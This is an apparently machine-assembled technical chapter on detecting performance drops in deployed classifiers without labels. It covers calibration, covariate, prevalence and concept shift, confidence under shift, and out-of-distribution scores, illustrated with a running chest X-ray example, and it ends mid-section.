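# Confidence, disagreement and out-of-distribution scores as alarms for falling model performance

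## What an alarm without labels is asked to detect

Label-free performance monitoring means watching a deployed machine-learning model for a rise in errors before anyone knows which of its predictions are right. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Before deployment, developers measure a classifier's error rate by comparing its predictions with labels (the correct classes, according to an expert or a later test). After deployment, labels come late or not at all, so operators rely on what they can compute from the inputs and the model alone: how confident the model is, how much several models disagree, how unfamiliar an input looks, and how many classes a statistical procedure cannot rule out. Whether any of these numbers changes with the error rate depends a good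 deal on what is different in the world since deployment.

### How a classifier produces a probability

Most neural-network classifiers end by computing one raw score per class. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are positive and sum to one. With two classes, they depend only on the difference between the scores. A lead of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 2.75 gives it 0.94. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

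Unlike confidence, predictive entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In bits it is H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The predictions (0.51, 0.44, 0.05) and (0.51, 0.245, 0.245) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 1.23 and 1.49 bits. With only two classes, entropy falls as confidence rises, so both scores rank cases by uncertainty in the same order.

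A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, defined a model as perfectly calibrated within a given data distribution if, for every confidence value s, the share of correct predictions at that confidence is s. Because the definition applies to one distribution, a model can satisfy it at one hospital and fail it at another.

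The usual measure of departure from this ideal is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads, six of them correct. With five equal bins, two of them empty, the arithmetic is:

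| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104. Over all nine predictions, mean confidence is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667. The difference is only 0.049 because under-confidence in the middle bin offsets over-confidence in the other two. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Using ten bins instead of five gives 0.18 on the same data, or 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 moves to the bin above. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, says the binned estimate is biased and tends to be too high.

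A calibrated model can still perform poorly. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7, on data where 70% of the pictures show cats. Its ECE is zero, but it is wrong on 30% of the pictures. Measuring ECE also requires labels, so operators can measure it on the reference data, the labelled cases from the period or site where they established the model's performance. During deployment, they can only assume that it has not changed.

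### Why the labels come late, or never

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give the usual reasons why labels are missing after deployment: they cost money, take human work, and often depend on something that has not happened yet. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, reports the typical wait for labels for four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. The wait was 1–3 days for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, 3–14 days for sepsis, 7–30 days for 30-day outcomes predicted from scans, and 2–8 weeks for confirmed diagnoses in outpatient clinics. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period and also finds it in card fraud, where customers take days or weeks to report a charge they did not make.

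Sometimes no label ever arrives. In radiology, the label is often a radiologist's own reading. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that would clear X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist, and points out that the usual discrepancy audits can't be done without a human report. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared films. Reading every image is not feasible at scale. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 in-house radiology algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic checks there cover crashes, image routing and new scanner models, but it still takes a person to find an output that is wrong.

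Acting on a prediction can also make its label misleading. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the patient does not deteriorate, and a good prediction is recorded as wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that the outcome needed for direct validation may then never be observable, and that ethical and regulatory limits can rule out an untreated comparison group.

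Software can extract substitute labels from written radiology reports, but these labels may not match what the images show. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) found near-zero agreement between such labels and experts' reading of the images, mostly because the reports did not mention the finding. An operator who scores a model against report labels is therefore partly measuring what radiologists choose to write down. Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a post-deployment surveillance plan, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

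### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between an input X and its correct label Y, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from elderly patients and now serves younger ones. Doctors would still give any particular patient the same diagnosis, but more of the patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data.

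Prevalence shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the distribution of features within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. An outbreak is the standard example. Guan and colleagues describe a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, now used at one where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for any given set of findings rise by a factor of (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. If the model's probabilities were accurate at the old hospital, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of about 49% at the new one. The model may still rank patients well even though all its risk estimates are too low.

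Concept shift is a change in which label is correct for a given input. For example, revised guidelines can change the diagnosis for the same test results. Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), as the sepsis figures show, but only through the base rate. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) described centres in the same project grading images on slightly different scales. They saw no clear remedy except to reconcile or redo the labels, which is tedious.

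When concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, the model's outputs don't change either, so no signal computed only from inputs and outputs can detect it. In Solozobov's simulations on about 590,000 transactions, a composite of label-free indicators caught covariate and mixed shifts in every monitoring window but missed concept shift whenever the features did not change.

Real shifts seldom involve only one type of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, pointed out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is and, through mutations and partly effective vaccines, how it presents. The type still matters when choosing a repair. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warned that the light recalibration that corrects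 a prevalence shift may drastically worsen calibration if the cause is covariate shift.

### The event as an inequality

Any of these shifts may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas drew a case in which one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of the data and a good classifier goes on separating them well, because they were far apart to begin with. Their proposal was to set the type of shift aside and define the event by its effect on error:

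error in the monitoring window > error on the reference data + ε

The monitoring window is the batch or stretch of unlabelled deployment data being examined, and ε is the tolerance, the rise in error that the operators will accept. A shift is harmful if it makes the inequality true and benign otherwise, however large it looks.

A binary chest X-ray classifier will serve as the running example from here on. Suppose the hospital sets ε at 0.05.

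| | Reference data | A later week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 1,000, with labels | 1,000, without labels |
| Mean confidence | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80, unknown to the operators |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.20, unknown to the operators |

Since the error of 0.20 is more than 0.15, the shift is harmful and the alarm should sound. The operators see only a fall of 0.06 in mean confidence. The classifier was overconfident by 0.04 on the reference data and by 0.08 in the later week, but they would need labels to know that. An operator who took mean confidence for accuracy would estimate the week's error at 0.12 and do nothing.

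The inequality does not specify how to measure error. Here error is the share of wrong predictions, but other measures can give different results from it and from each other. In the first six months of Kopanitsa's intensive-care model, AUROC (the chance that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who does not) fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. Over the same period the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Whether the fall in calibration slope was harmful depends on whether the ward uses the ranking of patients or the predicted risks themselves.

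The period over which the error is averaged also matters. For data that drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas averaged the error over everything since monitoring began. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does the same and extends the inequality to unlabelled data. Suppose the X-ray classifier has an error of 0.10 for fifty weeks, which then rises to 0.20. The running average passes 0.15 only after another fifty weeks. A one-week average passes it at once but is noisier. With 1,000 cases and a true error of 0.10, the observed error commonly varies by 0.02 either way.

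Many monitors test whether the data have changed, not whether performance has fallen. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated these two questions in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. A monitor of the representations raised an alarm for all six alterations, even though every output stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

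A jump in a model's outputs is also ambiguous. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says that the new mix of patients may have made the model worse, but that accurate alerts can also overwhelm a ward with too few resources. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in that first COVID-19 wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts could have been accurate. The number of alerts alone could not show whether the model had become worse.

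### One case, one batch, one stream

People use the word "monitoring" for three jobs that need different things from a signal. The first is flagging doubtful inputs, which means deciding case by case, for example, whether a radiologist should look at a scan before anyone relies on the prediction. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes such a system for software that detects bleeding in the skull. The signal's ranking has to separate doubtful cases from sound ones, but its absolute level hardly matters. Flags are also the only defence against a single unreadable image, which can produce a confident error without noticeably changing any weekly average.

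Estimating accuracy on a batch means producing one number for the whole window, so what matters is the average score. A rule that assigned 0.80 to every X-ray in the later week would estimate that week's accuracy perfectly but would not help find the 200 wrong predictions.

Monitoring a model over time means deciding repeatedly whether to raise an alarm. The signal must change when error crosses the tolerance and otherwise stay stable, and the decision rule must remain reliable when applied repeatedly. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing goes wrong is 93%.

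A false alarm here is one that sounds when error has not risen beyond the tolerance. By this definition, all six alarms in Badea and colleagues' experiment were false, though the statistics behind them were sound. A missed alarm is a failure to sound after a harmful shift, and detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the shift and the alarm. Amoukou and colleagues require the probability of ever raising a false alarm during the deployment to stay below a chosen level α, and they require an alarm to follow a harmful shift with probability close to one. The second requirement sets no deadline, so a monitor could meet it and still be too slow to be useful.

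How quickly an alarm must work to be useful depends on how soon the labels arrive. Labels for Kopanitsa's intensive-care model arrive within three days, so an alarm that needs a week of unlabelled data adds little. For the outpatient diagnosis model, the same alarm could arrive up to seven weeks before the labels.

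## Why confidence can stay high while errors rise

Confidence, disagreement, OOD scores and prediction sets are all computed from unlabelled inputs, one or more models, and the labelled reference data. These can be identical in a week when a classifier does well and a week when it does badly, which limits every method in the chapters that follow.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the later week of the running example, the classifier has a mean confidence of 0.88 on 1,000 X-rays. In World A, 900 of its predictions are right. World B has the same reference data, images and all the same classifier outputs, but the correct labels of 100 of those 900 X-rays are swapped, so only 800 predictions are right. The reference error is 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.05, so World A, with an error of 0.10, is benign, and World B, with an error of 0.20, is harmful.

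Any procedure that doesn't use the week's labels receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it returns the same estimate. An estimate of 0.90 is wrong by 0.10 in World B, and an estimate of 0.80 is wrong by 0.10 in World A. An estimate of 0.85 has the smallest worst-case error, because it is wrong by 0.05 in both.

An alarm has the same problem, because it sounds in both worlds or in neither. Adding randomness doesn't help, because an alarm that sounds with probability p has the same chance p of catching the harmful shift as of giving a false alarm. Adding a second model or an OOD score doesn't help either, because these also give the same results in both worlds.

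The swap could realistically happen if, for example, the 100 films showed faint shadows that radiologists stopped reporting as pneumonia after the guidelines changed.

### When accuracy can be worked out anyway

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The proof assumes an operator who knows exactly how inputs and labels are distributed in the reference data and how inputs are distributed in deployment. Even then, the operator can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X) in deployment.

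Anyone who knows both P(X) and P(Y|X) can compute the error, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose two different label distributions, P and P′, both fit everything the operator knows. Consider a classifier that predicts "no pneumonia" wherever P makes pneumonia more likely than P′ does, and "pneumonia" wherever P makes it less likely. On every input where the two distributions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under P. Its error rate is therefore higher under P than under P′, even though both fit the same data.

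Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. The classifier in the proof is chosen to suit the difference between P and P′, and for a particular classifier the differences might cancel out. If the guideline revision swapped the labels of 50 films that the classifier had right and 50 that it had wrong, accuracy would stay at 0.90. But an operator without labels could not check whether this had happened.

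Garg and colleagues name two assumptions, either of which makes accuracy computable again. The first is covariate shift, provided that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the reference data. The operator then weights each reference case by how much more or less common its kind of input has become. The second is prevalence shift, where the operator weights each case by the change in its class's frequency. Operators can estimate these changes from unlabelled inputs if the classes look different enough.

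The operator still has to know which assumption holds. Suppose a simple classifier predicts pneumonia whenever a film shows a shadow. Of 1,000 reference films, 100 come from patients with pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90 of those films and on 90 of the other 900, so the error rate is 0.10. In deployment, the share of films with a shadow rises from 18% to 50%.

| Per 1,000 films in deployment | If it is a prevalence shift | If it is a covariate shift |
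| --- | --- | --- |
| What has stayed the same | How often each class shows a shadow | How often a shadow means pneumonia |
| Wrong among the 500 with a shadow | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong among the 500 without | 50 | 6 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.256 |

Both columns fit the same reference data and the same unlabelled films. One calls for no alarm and the other for an urgent one.

### Far from the training data

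The covariate-shift repair excludes inputs unlike anything in the reference data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a very common family, confidence on such inputs climbs towards 1 rather than dropping to chance.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. While every unit stays on its side of zero, the whole network is just a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the score of class k is

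f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a straight line cannot return to one it has left. In that final region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x eventually has the highest score, its lead grows linearly with α, and softmax converts that lead into a probability that approaches 1. If the lead is 0.5α − 1, confidence is 0.73 at α = 4, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v_k in that region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

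Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled without limit. But they also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it was still confident on images that fit none of those classes. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the house numbers and the noise, but still far above the chance level of 0.10.

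Training the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence, reduced mean confidence to 0.100 on noise and 0.263 on house numbers. This helped least on the images most like the training data. Mean confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, was 0.764 with or without the extra training.

Whether confidence climbs towards 1 far from the training data depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks which score inputs by their closeness to stored training examples give all classes nearly equal probabilities there. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that classify rows of a table, whose output settles on a constant under certain shifts. Mean confidence then falls in line with accuracy if the constant confidence matches how common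 the predicted class is among the shifted cases. If the model predicts "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.6 for every unfamiliar patient, its confidence is accurate when 60% of them are free of pneumonia and 0.2 too high when 40% are. Without labels, the operator doesn't know the true percentage and so can't tell whether the confidence is accurate.

### A shortcut that survives the shift

Even inputs close to the training data can cause confident errors if the classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data without determining it. Suppose that every film carries a printed marker showing whether it came from the portable or the fixed scanner. In the reference data, the portable marker appears mostly on films of patients with pneumonia and the fixed marker mostly on the others. A classifier can then learn to rely on the marker as well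 as on the lungs.

Garg and colleagues analyse a classifier of this kind, which adds up one feature that always indicates the correct class and one that only correlates with it. Suppose, for example, that the lungs add 1 to the score of the correct class and the marker adds 3 to the score of the class it usually accompanies. When both favour the correct class, it leads by 4 and the classifier chooses it with confidence 0.98. The classifier is still 0.88 confident when the marker favours the wrong class, because that class then leads by 2.

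If the marker agrees with the lungs on 90% of the reference films, accuracy is 0.90 and mean confidence is 0.972. If the hospital then starts using the portable scanner more widely and agreement drops to 80%, accuracy falls to 0.80 but mean confidence falls only to 0.962. At 50% agreement, accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is still 0.93. Mean confidence falls much less than accuracy because the marker is as visible as before and still adds 3 to one score or the other. In this example the wrong predictions have lower confidence than the right ones, so a method that counts predictions below a threshold, such as the one Garg and colleagues propose, can recover the accuracy.

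*VL-Calibration* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, includes a manual review of 1,000 answers. Among wrong answers with confidence above 0.40, the main cause was visual hallucination, where the model described things that were not in the picture. Other errors came from shortcuts, where the model's prior expectations overrode what the image showed. The 0.40 cut-off is low, so the review covers many answers that an operator would not call confident.

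### How little confidence moves

Two studies from 2026 measured both accuracy and mean confidence. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories while withholding some of the subtypes. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on clear pictures of others, for which the correct answer is still "dog". Their largest test, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 new ones for testing. They trained five architectures from scratch, including ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

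*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models of about two billion parameters on questions about 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels each. For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, Ferdous recorded both the confidence number it gave when asked and the mean probability it assigned to the tokens (pieces of words) in its answer.

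| Model | Shift | Accuracy, % | Mean confidence, % | Points of confidence lost per point of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T | New subtypes, ImageNet-25 | 91.3 → 61.3 | 95.4 → 86.7 | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | New subtypes, 17 kinds of living thing | 79.8 → 42.5 | 91.2 → 82.0 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | New subtypes, 26 kinds of object | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T | New species, iNaturalist | 79.5 → 69.6 | 91.7 → 89.6 | 0.22 |
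| Qwen2-VL-2B, stated confidence | Severe low light | 99 → 22 | Down 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, token probability | Severe low light | 99 → 22 | Down 5.7 | 0.07 |

In all 22 combinations of model and dataset that Su and colleagues tried, confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy. The iNaturalist row is the most worrying for an operator, who would want an alarm for a ten-point drop in accuracy but could easily attribute a two-point drop in confidence to chance.

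Su and colleagues also tested whether the same loss of accuracy would affect confidence in the same way if it had a different cause. They damaged pictures of familiar subtypes with noise, blur and similar corruptions until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and 9.9 points on the new subtypes. On ImageNet-25, it fell by 18.6 and 10.8 points respectively, while accuracy fell by about 30 points in each case. An operator who assumed that confidence falls in proportion to accuracy, and estimated the ratio from corrupted images, would infer from the 10.8-point drop that accuracy had fallen by about 18 points.

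Image corruption doesn't always lower confidence much either. In Ferdous's study, accuracy under severe low light was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but confidence barely changed. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% under the other five kinds of corruption, so nearly all the evidence of failure comes from one condition with 100 pictures. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Ferdous did not test whether larger ones do better.

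Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar failure in satellite and aerial images. They put simple classifiers on top of 16 pretrained image encoders and added simulated cloud. At the heaviest setting, mean accuracy was 0.15, yet the classifiers remained so overconfident that a rule to withhold low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none. Overconfidence grew more with encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than with those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues link this to the former encoders' internal representations, which changed less under corruption but lost just as much task-relevant information. When the representation hardly changes, the classifier's confidence tends to stay about the same.

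Confidence can also be equally high on two tasks of very different difficulty. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on undamaged images. Its answers to open questions had a mean confidence of about 0.999 and were right 55.6% of the time. Its captions also fell in the top confidence bin, and 91% of them counted as correct, although a caption needed only one matching word. If users of such a model switched from captions to questions, its error would rise steeply and its mean confidence would not show it.

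### Labels that change while the inputs do not

If World A describes March and World B describes April, the change between them is a concept shift. Error doubles, but mean confidence stays exactly the same.

Better training can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts and lower its confidence on noise, but it can't make confidence fall when the correct labels change while the model and its inputs stay the same. In fraud detection this can be deliberate. Solozobov notes that fraudsters change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

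### Calibration that does not carry over

The usual way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that best fits the labelled reference data, so it may not fit the shifted data.

In Ferdous's test of Qwen2-VL-2B, temperature scaling improved calibration on clean photographs but worsened it in severe low light. On clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time with a stated confidence of about 0.90, so it was underconfident. The best temperature, T = 0.50, cut the calibration error there from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, where accuracy was 22%, the same correction raised confidence from about 0.87 to about 0.98 and increased the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

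Confidence can also fall less than accuracy in stronger image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer networks were underconfident on the reference data. As the images were corrupted more heavily, their calibration error fell along with their accuracy, because confidence fell less than accuracy and this reduced the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence in advance, so none is left to offset the smaller fall in confidence. For EVA, temperature scaling made calibration error worse than no correction at the two heaviest corruption levels, by 0.018 and 0.034.

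The helpful pattern did not carry over to skin lesion images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the difference to the newer networks' extensive pretraining on images similar to ImageNet's.

More elaborate corrections can improve calibration under shift but worsen it on the reference data. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, temperature scaling and deep ensembles could not counteract the damage from cloud. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that takes distance from the training data into account, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, often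 found a similar trade-off across eight tasks, four of them medical, with real changes of scanner, population or laboratory procedure. Developers can usually measure calibration only on the reference data, so if they choose the method with the lowest error there, they may choose one that is worse under shift.

Recalibration also cannot restore confidence's ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones, because it rescales confidence values but hardly changes their order. Su and colleagues found that this ability declined on new subtypes. AUROC fell by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 on their other four datasets.

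### When confidence falls and accuracy does not

Confidence can also fall when errors have not risen, which produces false alarms. Temperature scaling is again the simplest case, because dividing every score by the same number never changes which score is largest. Suppose a software update to the X-ray classifier divides its scores by 1.38. If every film had a confidence of 0.94 before, every film now has 0.88. Confidence has fallen by 0.06, as in the running example, but the predictions have not changed.

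A shortcut can also make confidence and accuracy move in opposite directions. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example stops printing either scanner's marker on its films, so that only the lungs contribute to the score. The correct class now always scores 1 point higher than the other. Accuracy rises from 0.90 to 1.00, but mean confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.73, which would set off an alarm for falling confidence.

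Answer length can have a similar effect in language models. Erol measured confidence as an average of token probabilities and found that the small model SmolVLM2-500M was heavily underconfident on captions, with 92.2% of them correct under the lenient scoring and a calibration error of 0.431. He thinks this is partly because longer captions contain more low-probability words, which lower the average even when the caption is right. If so, requests for longer answers could lower the model's measured confidence without making its answers worse.

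## Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

Confidence can stay high on inputs unlike anything in the reference data, so developers use out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to catch such inputs. An OOD score measures how unlike the reference data a single input appears. Most OOD scores use values the classifier already computes, either its raw class scores z or its features h, the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer of the network passes to the last. In this chapter, a higher OOD score means a less familiar input.

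### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest OOD score is confidence turned upside down. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability, which is another name for confidence. The score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

A network's confidence can rank inputs well by familiarity even when it is far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 0.91. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so a noise image scored as less familiar than a digit about 90% of the time.

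Softmax uses only the differences between raw scores and discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

An input's energy is roughly its largest raw score with the sign reversed. An X-ray with raw scores of 10 and 7.25 and another with scores of 4 and 1.25 both get a confidence of 0.94, but their energies are −10.06 and −4.06. The second looks less familiar because its energy is higher. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph had a confidence of 1.00 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

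Ordinary training doesn't directly control the level of the energy score, because adding the same amount to every raw score changes the energy but not the probabilities that determine the training loss. Energy can also fail far from the training data, where Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1. If the largest raw score also keeps growing there, energy falls without limit and the input looks extremely familiar.

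Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. In the version that *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes, one computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

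The matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the reference data vary a lot. Suppose the X-ray classifier has two features. One separates the classes. Its mean is 2 for pneumonia and −2 for no pneumonia, and its standard deviation is 1 within each class. The other follows image contrast, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 in both classes.

*Relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the centre of all the reference data, measured with the covariance of the whole set, from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the two classes are equally common, the variances for the whole set are 5 and 9.

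| Film | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to all reference data | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical pneumonia | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Pneumonia, unusual contrast | (2, 6) | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Halfway between the classes | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The plain distance can't distinguish the last two films. The relative distance can, because it cancels the unusual contrast, which has nothing to do with class, and singles out the film that fits neither class. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced the relative distance because the plain distance often fails on inputs that resemble the reference data. But the relative distance may miss a change in contrast caused by a faulty scanner.

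The plain Mahalanobis distance works much better with some networks than with others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced this to large differences in the length of feature vectors. Across 44 models, they found that rescaling every vector to length one helped consistently.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the reference data. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. With k = 1, a single odd reference film would make every film like it look familiar, so developers usually choose a larger k. They also have to store the reference features.

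### From a score to a flag, and from flags to an alarm

To turn a score into a flag, the hospital in the running example scores its 1,000 reference X-rays and sets the threshold so that it flags 50 of them. The reference X-rays should be ones that the network did not train on, because training X-rays tend to look more familiar to it than new ones. The threshold flags 5% of the reference X-rays whether the classifier's error is 0.01 or 0.30.

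If nothing changes, a week of 1,000 films should produce about 50 flags. Chance variation in that week's films gives the count a standard deviation of about 7, and chance variation in the reference films used to set the threshold gives another 7 or so. The combined standard deviation is about 10. If the hospital sounds the alarm above 70 flags, the chance of a false alarm in a given week is about 2%.

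The table shows possible results of that rule in three different weeks. The tolerance and reference error are still 0.05 and 0.10.

| What changed | Films with a flag (wrong predictions) | Films without (wrong predictions) | Error | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New scanner that the classifier handles well | 400 (40) | 600 (60) | 0.10 | False alarm |
| The later week of the running example | 120 (40) | 880 (160) | 0.20 | Correct alarm |
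| Revised guidelines, same kind of films | 50 (15) | 950 (185) | 0.20 | Missed alarm |

The harmless week produces the most flags. Even when the alarm is correct, a radiologist who rereads only the 120 flagged films will find 40 of the 200 errors.

### What benchmark grades measure

To grade an OOD score, researchers usually take a classifier's own test set as the familiar data and a different dataset as the unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which treats familiar inputs as the positives. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. In Liu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with six unfamiliar datasets, the average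 FPR95 was 51% for confidence and 33% for energy.

FPR95 also determines how many unfamiliar inputs it takes to set off the hospital's alarm. If a share q of the week's films is unfamiliar, the expected share with a flag is

0.05 × (1 − q) + (1 − FPR95) × q

With an FPR95 of 33%, the share of films flagged reaches the alarm line of 7% when about 3% of films are unfamiliar. With an FPR95 of 80%, it reaches that line when 13% are unfamiliar.

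Hendrycks and Gimpel graded confidence separately on finding errors and on telling datasets apart. The second grade doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, confidence separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.96. It separated words in tweets from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of 0.80, and words in weblogs with only 0.61.

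### Unfamiliar successes and familiar errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers should grade monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions, and described two ways this differs from detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

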